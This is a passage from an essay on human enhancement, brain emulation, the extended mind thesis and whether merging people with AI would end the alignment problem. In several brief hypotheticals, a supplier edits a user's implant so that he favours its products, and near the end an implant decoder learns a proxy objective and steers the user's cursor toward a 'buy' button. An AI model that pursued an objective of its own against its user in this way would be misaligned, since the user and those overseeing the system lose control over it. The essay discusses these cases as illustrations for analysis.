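### Embryo selection, gene editing and drugs

Fertility clinics usually create several embryos and implant one or two. To select for intelligence, a laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a predicted score. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. On average, they gain

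gain = m × s

where s is the standard deviation of the predicted scores among the embryos, in IQ points, and m is how many standard deviations the best embryo is likely to be above the average one. With two embryos m is 0.56, with ten it is 1.54 and with 100 it is 2.51.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumes that the embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which would require a far better predictor than anyone had. On that assumption, selecting the best of ten embryos gains 11.5 points and the best of 100 gains 18.8, so a tenfold increase in embryos adds only about seven points. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that the predictors of the time would add about 2.5 points with ten embryos. In 2024 the Guardian reported that the company Heliospect Genomics claimed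 a gain of more than six points, but the company was trying to sell the service.

Even a modest average gain in IQ would greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If a whole generation gained 11.5 points and the spread of scores stayed the same, about one in 78 would. Society would have many more gifted researchers, though nearly all would still be within the existing human range.

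Genetic enhancement would also be slow to have an effect, because enhanced children would have to grow up first. A child born in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052. Biologists may eventually be able to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, as they have done with mice, and then breed several generations of embryos in the laboratory before any child is born. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that ten such rounds could raise IQ by up to 130 points, but the resulting child would still need years to reach adulthood.

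Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA instead of choosing among the embryos a couple already has. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, most of which change IQ by a small fraction of a point. If each edit added a fifth of a point and the effects added up, 100 correct edits would raise IQ by 20 points. Geneticists often know only which stretch of DNA matters, not which variant within it, so many edits might do nothing. Editing an adult's brain would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but some variants probably have their effect while the brain is developing.

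Drugs act within hours but improve cognition only slightly in healthy people. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) combined the results of earlier trials. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by about 0.2 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.1, while amphetamine had no clear effect.

Chalmers accepts that enhanced people might discover better enhancements and so start an intelligence explosion. He expects this to be at most a first stage, because biological processing is slow and the layout of the brain probably limits what it can think. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs billions of cycles.

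### From a brain to a running program

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three ways to move a mind into a computer. Destructive uploading preserves and slices the brain, records its cells and connections layer by layer, and loads this information into a computer model. Gradual uploading replaces neurons one at a time with devices that have learned to imitate them. Nondestructive uploading would scan a living brain from outside. Whether any of these methods would produce a working mind and whether they would preserve the person are separate questions.

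No existing nondestructive scanner has the resolution needed for brain emulation. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo whose author worked with an AI model, telling individual synapses apart requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres. Functional MRI reaches about 100 micrometres, which is more than 6,000 times too coarse.

Current research on animals therefore follows the destructive method. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides this method into three tasks. First, researchers record how neurons behave in a living animal. Second, after the animal dies, they fix its brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct the places where it has joined two cells or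 cut one in half. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Third, modellers give each neuron an equation, fit the equations to any recordings they have, and connect the model to a virtual or robotic body.

One of the simplest equations treats a neuron as a leaky container:

τ dV/dt = V<sub>rest</sub> − V + I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, I is the input from other neurons and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting level. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a signal to the neurons it connects to, and then resets.

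Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it behaves like the brain for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if a user asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would have the writer's memory of the event, if the writer had one.

### Worm, fly, mouse and human

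The table combines findings from Zanichelli and colleagues, neuron counts from the web edition of their *Research Report* (2025), and the simulations described below.

| Animal | Neurons | Best map | Most advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | About ten complete connectomes | Reproduces basic movement in a virtual body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | Reproduces some circuits and reflexes |
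| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete brain and nerve cord | Predicts some responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Simulates the cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Simulates simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Troitsky Variant, explains how Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley built the fly model from a connectome. They set the strength of each connection by counting synapses and used a prediction from microscope images to decide whether it excites or inhibits. Nobody can measure the firing threshold of every cell, so they gave all the neurons the same one. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal spread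 through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They also predicted which neurons would be active along the way and switched those neurons on in living flies, which confirmed some of the predictions but not others.

In March 2026, Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed "91% behavior accuracy". Neuroscientists quickly objected. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the model seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so it was unclear how the brain controlled the legs. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, had told the company not to make the claim without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*.

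Two weeks later, another group gave a reason to distrust such videos. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how the group used a neural network based on a worm's connectome to control a virtual fly's body. The worm's wiring could make the fly walk once machine learning had fitted the two together, so lifelike walking is poor evidence that a model has captured the fly's brain. Better maps will remove one of the gaps. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far.

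Simulations of mammal brains are larger but rest on less biological data. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Much of the model's wiring is inferred, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex at the level of synapses.

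In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. The Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer* explains that the team estimated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation took 120 seconds to produce one second of brain activity and covered about five minutes in all. It showed that a computer can handle that many simple neurons, but it showed little about how close anyone is to emulating a person.

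### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but nobody has yet emulated the worm faithfully. A connectome records where neurons touch and how often, but not how strong the signal is at each contact or how the contact changes as the animal learns. It also leaves out chemicals such as octopamine, which can change how whole groups of neurons respond. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but very little about its receptors. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue with a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its details, can also show some of these receptors.

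Learning is the hardest part to model. A neuron's response to a signal takes milliseconds, and physiologists understand it fairly well. Synapses change strength over minutes and hours, and the brain grows and removes connections over days and weeks. Measuring these changes would require following the same synapses in a living brain, but the methods that image synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue. Most models therefore keep every connection fixed. The 2026 memo predicts that an emulation of this kind would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes before its inability to form new memories became noticeable.

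Small errors in the rules for learning could also change someone's personality. Antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines impair memory, although both leave the brain's wiring largely unchanged. According to the memo, an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble a person on long-term medication, recognisable but with different moods and habits of learning.

### The cost of a human emulation

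Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron cost $16,500 in the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to about $86 billion.

Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, but estimates of the cost and time required have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that human corrections alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Asimov Press now considers it possible in five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron, because of expansion microscopy, coloured protein labels that make neurons easier to tell apart, and better tracing software.

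By the memo's estimate, imaging a human brain would cost about $100 billion with today's electron microscopes, or perhaps $4 billion with light microscopes that combined the best speed and the best resolution, which are now available only separately. The images would take up about a zettabyte, enough to fill a billion one-terabyte drives. If people had to correct the tracing at 3.5 hours per neuron, the rate for one human sample, the work would take 300 billion hours, so the project depends on software that can trace neurons with almost no human help.

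Running the emulation would also be expensive. The memo estimates that emulating one human brain in real time needs 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a central figure of 20,000. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. The cost may be higher still, because the memo says that the state of the synapses takes up at least three petabytes, which would fill the memory of 37,500 chips unless programmers found a way to compress it.

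### Speed, copies and edits

Even a perfect emulation would be only as intelligent as the original brain. But once the brain is a program, its owner can run it faster, copy it or change it.

Extra speed gives the emulation more time to think, but according to the memo, present hardware probably could not provide much of it. The program has to update every neuron once every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips have to exchange signals before the next update. At N times human speed, each update and exchange must finish within 100/N microseconds. That leaves 20 microseconds at five times human speed, which may be enough, but only one microsecond at 100 times, about as long as a single message between chips takes.

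Copying an emulated brain saves the time it takes to educate another person. An emulated surgeon or physicist with 20 years of training could be turned into 1,000 in the time it takes to copy the file. But the copies would begin with the same knowledge and blind spots, so they might contribute less than 1,000 different experts would.

Only editing could produce what Vinge called strong superhumanity, a mind that is better and not just faster or copied many times. An emulation could have extra neurons, a larger working memory or connections that would not fit in a skull. Researchers could save a copy, make a change, test the result and restore the saved version if the change did harm. However, they would be experimenting on someone who may be conscious and who might not agree afterwards that the change did harm.

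### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson worked out the economics of copying in *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation. He assumes that emulations arrive before other human-level AI and that people may copy them freely. An employer will then make another copy of a worker whenever the copy earns more than it costs to run. Each copy adds to the supply of labour, so wages fall until they barely cover hardware, power and cooling. Ordinary people cannot live on such wages, so they depend on savings, investments or charity.

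Employers would copy the most productive workers, so Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. A worker could also create a short-lived copy for a single task, and the copy would then end or retire and run at a slower speed. He supposes a typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a person and the economy doubles roughly every month. The age of ems might last only a year or two, though it would seem like many lifetimes to them.

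The wage argument would apply to any capable AI worker that costs less to copy than to train. A government could try to keep wages from falling by limiting copies or setting a minimum wage, but employers could move to places without such a law. The timetable is harder to accept because, at the memo's prices, an em running at one to five times human speed would cost $8,000 to $40,000 for each hour of work, against about $200 for a senior professional. Computing would have to become 40 to 200 times cheaper before the first em could compete, which would take 11 to 15 years if prices halved every two years. Running an em at a thousand times human speed would leave a tenth of a microsecond for each update, which would require simpler models of neurons or very different chips.

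### The case for human-based AI first

Chalmers calls enhanced and emulated people "human-based AI". The strategic argument is that the first minds above human level should be human-based because they would start with human values. They could then use their extra ability to make other AI safe or to prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* grants that a true emulation would be "aligned or mostly-aligned" and well worth its risks.

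The essay objects to the path to that goal, because researchers will understand parts of the brain long before they can emulate all of it, and AI developers could use those parts without also copying human values. Solving the whole problem would be very good, but solving between 5 and 95 percent of it would be bad, and a project is far more likely to stop in that range. The essay mentions a company called Flourish, which has $500 million in funding and already wants to find the brain's "core algorithm".

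The work would be hard to keep secret because it needs many specialists over many years. Even a project that tried to copy the brain without understanding it would have to test its methods on small pieces of brain, and those methods would be useful to others. Filling gaps in the copy with machine learning could also make the system more capable but less human, because it is easier to train a component that works than one that works as the human component does.

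Defenders of the research can reply that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. The memo estimates that a $100 million investment in emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The essay agrees that the contribution has been small so far but attributes this to the field's slow progress, so the memo's estimate is more reassuring about research at present budgets than about a project close to success. The essay also presents connectomics as less worrying, because it maps the brain's wiring without revealing how the brain learns. If AI reaches the human level without help from neuroscience, partial emulations will have little to add.

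A complete emulation might not keep its values either. If a common drug can change how someone feels about other people, a large increase in intelligence could change much more. Supporters would answer that emulations can make small changes, compare themselves with earlier saved copies and ask other emulated people to judge the results. These precautions would catch a sudden change more easily than a slow one that every copy shared. Competition like that in Hanson's economy could shift values even if no one edited the emulations, because employers would make the most copies of people who accept endless work and don't mind ending when a task is done.

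Human values also may not make an emulation safe. People can be cruel and love power, and others of similar strength usually keep them in check. An emulation with thousands of copies and no equals would escape that check. Choosing trustworthy people to emulate would help, but nobody has seen how a person behaves with that much power and so little contact with ordinary life. Developers can inspect and retrain an artificial system in ways few people would accept for themselves. Emulating several people with different loyalties would restore some of the checks on power, but it would cost several times as much.

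The most serious objection is that emulation will probably come too late. Asimov Press expects a human brain to run on a computer within decades, while AI systems already do a substantial share of AI research. Even if human-level AI came first and took over the work on emulation, the memo estimates that it would need at least six months, and more probably over a year, to work out the rules of learning, test them on mice and scan a person. By then, improving the existing AI would be easier and far cheaper than improving an emulation.

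Advocates could reply that governments might halt AI development long enough for emulation to catch up. The memo examines this possibility by supposing that a moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and that emulation takes T months. If earlier research saves Δ months, the chance that this makes the difference is about

hΔe<sup>−hT</sup>

This chance is largest when h = 1/T. The memo estimates that spending $100 million now would save 0.3 months out of 12, which gives a chance of at most 0.9 percent. It assigns a probability of only 1 percent to a world in which countries agree to such a moratorium and emulations prove useful. Both numbers are guesses, but the formula shows why a small head start matters so little. It helps only if the moratorium collapses during the days it saved.

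Genetic enhancement would not produce partial emulations for AI developers to use, and enhanced people would still grow up among other people. But a moratorium would have to last about 25 years for the first enhanced children to become researchers. It would have an even chance of lasting that long only if its risk of collapse stayed below 3 percent a year.

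## Where a person ends and a machine begins

An emulated person would have human memories but no living cells, so it is unclear whether to call the result a human or an AI. According to the integration claim, which relies on cases like this, merging would leave no line between humans and AI, and without that line there would be no alignment problem. The second part applies only if the first is true.

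In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) argues that the line between person and machine is already disappearing. He calls the merger of humans and AI "a present reality" because language models learned from human writing and therefore reflect human values and reason in human concepts. He thinks the usual discussion of alignment obscures this by treating AI and humanity as two separate things whose interests may conflict.

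However, two things can share an origin and still be separate. Children get their genes from their parents and their language from the people around them, yet they become distinct people with their own aims. To decide whether a line remains between person and machine, we need a test of where a self ends.

### Three tests

The most familiar test is biological. It counts the living human organism as the person and everything else as equipment. The test is easy to apply, but it ignores what the parts do. A brain tumour would count as part of the person because it is made of their own living cells, even though it contributes nothing to their thinking, while an electronic part that restored a lost memory would count as equipment.

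Another test is functional role, under which a part belongs to a self if it functions as part of a mind, whatever it is made of. This test excludes the tumour and includes the memory device.

Vinge tentatively suggested a third test, the bandwidth of the connection. He thought ordinary ideas of good and evil assume isolated minds joined by slow links. After a singularity, minds might copy and merge pieces of themselves, or grow and shrink to fit a problem. Ethics might then need "rules for distinguishing self from others on the basis of bandwidth of connection". By this test, two systems would be one self if they exchanged information as freely as the regions of one brain, but not if they had to talk to each other.

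The tests often disagree.

| Case | Biological material | Functional role | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper notebook that someone uses as a memory | Outside the self | Inside | Outside |
| A chatbot whose answers the user checks | Outside | Probably outside | Outside |
| Laboratory-grown neurons joined to the brain | Inside | Depends on what they do | Depends on how densely they connect |
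| Electronic parts that have replaced every neuron | Outside | Inside | Inside |

Bandwidth is the weakest of the three. Speech carries more information per second than Neuralink's users can send by moving a cursor, so by this measure two people in conversation would be closer to being one self than a patient and an implant. The eye takes in far more than either, but watching a film does not make the film part of the viewer. Requiring fast two-way traffic would exclude the film, but it would still include two trading programs that exchange thousands of messages a second while each is designed to profit at the other's expense. Bandwidth limits how much two systems can affect each other, but it does not determine which has more influence or whether they have the same goals.

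### Otto's notebook

The best-known defence of the functional test is *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). It begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often press a button to turn a shape on the screen and find out whether it will fit. This takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning the shape in the imagination takes about a second. If a brain implant turned the shape as fast as the button does, most people would call that thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently only because it is outside the skull.

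"The Extended Mind" proposes a general rule known as the parity principle. Under this rule, a process in the outside world is part of a person's thinking if people would readily call it thinking had it happened in the head.

Clark and Chalmers extend this from thinking to beliefs with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, so he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have had a different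 belief, even though everything inside his skin was the same.

They give four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information without difficulty.
3. He accepts it automatically.
4. He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, and that is why it is there.

"The Extended Mind" leaves open whether a belief needs the fourth feature, past conscious endorsement, since people might acquire beliefs without noticing. A belief does not require a high-bandwidth link to memory. In the paper's example, Inga's friend Lucy has a poor link between her memory and the rest of her brain, so she recalls things less efficiently, but she still has a belief about the museum's address as long as she can retrieve it.

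Clark and Chalmers accept that conscious experience may happen entirely inside the head. But they conclude that the self, like the mind, extends beyond it, so that Otto is a combination of an organism and its notebook. Clark's name comes first on the paper because he believed the central thesis more strongly than Chalmers did.

### The objection from coupling

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. The joke illustrates what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, the mistake of inferring that something is part of a system from its close connection to that system. Nerve cells are connected to the muscles they control, but they are not part of those muscles.

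They argue that a theory of the mind must first explain what makes a process mental, and they propose that mental states have meaning in their own right. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would, and the ink in Otto's notebook also gets its meaning from convention, but a pattern of firing neurons has meaning without any such agreement.

Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process mental. *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010) argues that they also lack a scientific account of how brain states get their meaning. Without one, it is hard to show that the brain has an ingredient the notebook lacks. Their charge of fallacy is also a little unfair to Clark and Chalmers, who rely on what the notebook does as well as on how close it is. The notebook holds addresses to look up, unlike the trusted rock that Adams and Aizawa say the same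 reasoning would make part of someone's memory.

They also argued from the differences between brains and gadgets. Brains can process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, and the consumer electronics of the time could not. Machines can now do all three, so that evidence has weakened. But this gives the integration claim little support, because a machine that can think for itself is more like a colleague than a notebook. Clark and Chalmers allow that another person can hold some of your beliefs, such as a waiter who remembers what you like to eat. The waiter is still a separate person, with his own reasons for what he recommends.

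### Generative AI as part of a mind

A chatbot also differs from Otto's notebook in that it composes its answers, while the notebook gives back what Otto put there. A writer who accepts a sentence suggested by an AI has neither planned it beforehand nor retrieved it. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coin the word "midtended" for this process because it falls between what a person intends from within and what an outside process adds.

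Chatbots fit the four features badly. A user cannot have already accepted an answer that the chatbot has only just written, and a sensible user does not accept it automatically now, because models make mistakes. Someone who never checks the answers comes closer to Otto. The functional test therefore implies, awkwardly, that AI becomes more fully part of people's minds the less they question it.

More recently, Clark has considered whether external resources can extend a machine's thinking. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built "Digital Andy" by connecting a language model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, which contain almost a million words. When a user asks a question, a program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to the model along with the question. The model does not change, so the database serves as its external memory, much as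 Otto's notebook does for him. Smart and colleagues concluded that the model and its database together do not count as an extended thinking system.

Their question could still have a different answer for other systems, and the external part could be a person. Clark has held that human thinking can extend beyond the body but remains centred on the organism. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this with what it calls human-extended machine cognition, in which a machine is at the centre. A courier who goes where an app directs and reports what is there might fit that description. Even if a person and an AI form one system, the parity principle does not settle whether the AI has become part of the person or the person part of the AI.

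### A notebook that its maker can rewrite

Suppose Otto's notebook is now an app, and a gallery on 51st Street pays the company that runs it. The company replaces the museum's address in his notes with the gallery's. Otto looks up the museum, trusts the address as he always does, and walks to 51st Street.

Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe information that someone had planted in his notebook, but they do not answer. Otto might want to see an exhibition, and a company might change the address in his notebook to send him somewhere else without his noticing. If a belief has to be one he accepted in the past, he does not believe the new address, and the entry stopped being part of his mind when the company changed it. If past acceptance is unnecessary, he does believe the new address, and the company put that belief there. The company's goal conflicts with Otto's whether or not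 the entry is part of his mind.

A defender of the extended mind could point out that brains are vulnerable too. Clark and Chalmers note that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's memory, but say this possibility does not stop her memories from being beliefs. That seems right, but a surgeon would have to operate on Inga, while a company could alter a million notebooks overnight and might profit from doing so every day. The two cases differ in who has access and what they gain from it, which none of the three tests measures.

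The extended mind thesis offers a strong reason to protect the devices people think with. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If Otto's notebook is part of him, the company's edit is closer to unauthorised brain surgery than to a software update. However, the thesis gives no reason to expect that these devices will serve their users without protection.

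### Consciousness during gradual replacement

Otto's notebook has a visible edge, but gradually replacing a person's neurons with devices would leave no such boundary. The best case for the view that no line would remain between person and machine is one in which each device sends exactly the signals the neuron it replaced would have sent, though nobody can build such devices.

Chalmers uses it to argue that a fully electronic brain could be conscious. Since every new part does what the old one did, the person behaves normally throughout and continues to report having experiences. Consciousness could then do one of three things:

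- It could vanish suddenly. Some single replacement would have to switch it off. If that replacement involved a large part, engineers could divide the part into smaller ones and replace those in turn. Either the loss would turn out to be gradual after all, or one neuron, or something even smaller, would make the difference between full experience and none. Chalmers finds that extremely unlikely.
- It could fade. Halfway through, the person might see only in black and white, or no longer hear anything, while describing colours and music as before. Such a person would be conscious but badly wrong about their own experience, without being confused or ill in any ordinary way. Chalmers finds this implausible too.
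- It could stay the same. This is the option left, and if it holds at every stage, the finished electronic brain is conscious.

The argument is good, but it depends on a judgement of plausibility that no experiment of this kind could check, because the devices guarantee that the person will say the same things whether or not experience fades. Chalmers also predicts that people will stop doubting once their friends and relatives have partly electronic brains and behave normally. He is probably right, but people would be just as convinced if he were wrong about consciousness.

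Pigliucci, the critic who found Chalmers's premises empty, compared consciousness to photosynthesis in a 2014 reply on uploading. A computer can simulate photosynthesis in every detail without making any sugar. Chalmers accepts that some properties don't carry over to a simulation, since a simulated rainstorm is not wet. But he holds that others depend only on how a system is organised, so a simulated computer is still a computer. The replacement argument is meant to show that consciousness is a property of this second kind. He adds that nobody understands how neurons produce experience either, so our failure to understand how silicon could do so is no special reason to doubt that it can. That is fair, but it is no reason for confidence either. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider treats the matter as unresolved and advises caution about replacing parts of the brain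 that consciousness may need.

### Whether the same person survives

An electronic copy of your brain might be conscious and still be a different person. An exact twin would have the same kinds of experience as you, but if you died, you would not survive as the twin. Chalmers therefore treats personal identity as a separate question from consciousness, and finds strong arguments on both sides.

The argument against survival starts with a scan that leaves the original unharmed. Dave wakes up with his old body and brain, and a computer runs a copy. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the copy DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and has the claim to his house and friends. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave lives, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave.

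In the argument for survival, electronic parts replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It seems absurd that losing 1 percent would end him, and anyone who disagrees can imagine smaller steps, down to a single neuron. If Dave is the same person each month as he was the month before, then the fully electronic Dave is the original Dave. Chalmers then shortens the process to hours, minutes and seconds, and finds no point at which the speed should matter. At the limit, the process becomes instant uploading, which is death according to the first argument.

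An opponent can say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave slowly dies during gradual uploading. Chalmers answers that the matter in everyone's brain is replaced over a lifetime, so the same reasoning would mean that ordinary people are slowly dying too. He is unsure whether people would survive instant uploading but reasonably confident that they would survive gradual uploading, especially if they stayed conscious throughout.

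Professional philosophers are divided as well. A 2009 survey asked 931 of them about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact copy from new matter. Thirty-eight percent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 percent towards death. Those who thought a person continues through memory and other psychological links favoured survival by 67 percent to 22, while those who tied identity to the living body favoured death by 70 percent to 12. The survey did not ask about uploading, but the second group would probably be at least as pessimistic about it.

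Schneider's book raises a problem for the psychological view that matters more for merging than for copying. Advocates such as Kurzweil tend to think of a person as a pattern of information. But the purpose of merging is to change the pattern, so a large enough enhancement might replace the person it was supposed to improve. Vinge had a similar worry. He thought a mind of fixed capacity would start repeating itself after a few thousand years, but wondered what fellow feeling a much greater mind could have for the mind it grew from. Chalmers thinks people could survive enhancement if it happened one component at a time and each stage stayed psychologically close to the last.

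Derek Parfit, whose work shaped Chalmers's discussion, held that identity is not what matters in such cases. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of a brain into two bodies and both work well. The two resulting people cannot both be identical to the original person, since they are not identical to each other. But each has the kind of psychological connection to the original that people care about when they hope to survive, which Parfit thought was enough. Although the ownership of Dave's property would still have to be settled, on Parfit's view he could have what matters in survival through both BioDave and DigiDave.

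If Parfit is right, someone considering merging with a machine has less reason to worry about whether the result would strictly be them, and more reason to ask how much of their memory, character and values would continue. A system that took over a person's name and bank account but pursued aims it acquired in training would preserve very little of what Parfit thought important.

### From a blurred line to no difference

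Gradual replacement shows that there may be no sharp line between a human and a machine. There is no single month in Dave's hundred when he stops being biological. The integration claim infers from this that there would be no difference between humans and AI, which does not follow.

Each version of Dave differs from the one before by 1 percent of a brain, so half of the original brain is left after 50 months and none after 100. These accumulated differences don't undermine the argument for Dave's survival, because it relies on identity, which carries over from step to step: if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Similarity doesn't carry over this way, so the electronic Dave may be the same person as the original and still differ from him a great deal. For example, whoever runs the hardware could copy him, pause him or edit his memories.

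Estep gives an even better example, a car that learns from its driver and gradually takes over until the steering wheel no longer does anything. There may be no exact moment when control passes from driver to car, but a driver who tries to turn left will soon notice whether the wheel still works. Estep's main thesis is that agency in society passes in the same gradual way from the people who control AI to the AI itself, and he could not state this thesis without distinguishing the two. He also recommends further merging to protect against human extinction, and says people might still face a future in which humans and AI are separate, so even on his account the present merger is far from complete.

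Clark and Chalmers say that there may be no definite answer to whether a particular computer file is part of someone's beliefs, but that other cases are still clear. Similarly, we can be unsure how to classify someone with a half-electronic brain without doubting that a farmer with no implants is a person, or that a model in a data centre with no connection to a brain is a machine.

People could still choose to call enhanced humans and AIs by one name. In his argument for an intelligence explosion, Chalmers stipulated that minds with artificial parts count as artificial, so a sufficiently enhanced human is an AI+. Someone else could stipulate that anyone born human remains human, whatever parts they add. A woman with an artificial memory would be an AI by the first definition and a human by the second, but switching definitions would not change anything about her. Under the first definition,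 giving everyone an implant would end the division between humans and AI by leaving no humans, but this seems unlikely to make any AI safer.

Some questions have the same answers whichever definition people choose. Suppose Ana and Ben have both had their brains gradually replaced with the same parts. Nobody can change Ana's parts without her approval. Ben's supplier can update his at any time, and has adjusted them so that he likes its products and dislikes the thought of leaving. Ana and Ben get the same result on all three tests of where a self ends, and they fall on the same side of any definition of "human" based on material or origin. But Ana's own goals govern what she does, while Ben's behaviour partly serves his supplier because the supplier can change him.

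Whose interests count also does not depend on the label. If Ben is conscious, his suffering matters whether people call him a man or a machine. Implanting a chatbot in its user would not give it interests of its own if it has no experiences, and would not remove any experiences it does have.

The same questions apply to the broadest kind of merger, in which all of society is one system. In lectures at the University of Lisbon in 2024, Schneider argued that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain network. She warned of a new control problem, in which AI services from different companies organise themselves into larger systems that are hard to understand and that the usual alignment methods do not cover. People in such a network might have no more power to change it than a neuron has to change a brain.

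## Whether a merged agent would still have an alignment problem

Suppose that merging does remove the line between a person and an AI, at least for the people who merge. The integration claim then concludes that nothing is left to align. Its advocates rarely write out the steps, but the reasoning needs four premises:

1. Misalignment is a conflict between an AI's goals and a human's.
2. A person who merges with an AI becomes one agent with it.
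3. One agent has one set of goals.
4. In the merged agent, those goals are the human's.

Musk comes closest to holding this view. He told Wait But Why that a tightly connected AI would not be "other", because "it would be you". Altman hopes for a single team, which requires less, since its members can keep their own goals as long as they care about one another.

In January 2026, Musk was still arguing for his implants on the grounds that they would help people keep pace with AI, according to Olson (2026) in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*. This argument does not support the four premises, because a person can keep up with an AI and still be in conflict with it, as two well-matched chess players are.

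The first premise is too narrow. An aligned system pursues goals that the people it affects would endorse, and a merged agent would affect many people besides the person who merged. If a dictator merged perfectly with an AI, the two would have no conflict, but everyone else would still face an agent whose goals they don't endorse.

The second premise is ambiguous. "One agent" may mean that the parts are closely connected, as a person and an implant are. The premise could then be true, but the third would not follow, since closely connected parts can work against each other. Alternatively, "one agent" may mean that the parts work towards the same goals. The third premise is then true by definition, but nobody could say that a person and an AI had become one agent without first knowing that the AI shared the person's goals. Merging was supposed to make the AI share those goals, so the argument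 would be circular.

### Conflicting goals inside one agent

Ordinary people are already exceptions to the third premise. A smoker may want to quit and also want a cigarette. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that alignment presumes a stable and identifiable set of human values. An advocate of merging might welcome this objection, because a merged AI would share the person's own values, contradictions included, and would not need a list of them. But the AI would still have to act when the smoker's wishes conflicted. It could order the cigarettes or refuse to, and being joined to the smoker would not determine which it should do.

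A part of the merged agent could also have acquired its own objective. The decoder in a brain implant is a learned model, and *When Certificates Fail* (2026) applies to it the idea from alignment research that training can produce a model with a different objective from the one its designers used to train it.

Suppose engineers train an implant's decoder on screens where the button the user wants is nearly always the largest. A decoder that steers the cursor towards large buttons will score almost as well as one that follows the user's intentions, so training may produce either. If it produces the first, the cursor drifts to a large "buy" button when the user tries to click a small "cancel" link. The implant steers towards the wrong target even though it and the user are joined as tightly as present technology allows. The user can see this mistake, but a more capable component that made plans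 could pursue the wrong objective for a long time before anyone noticed.

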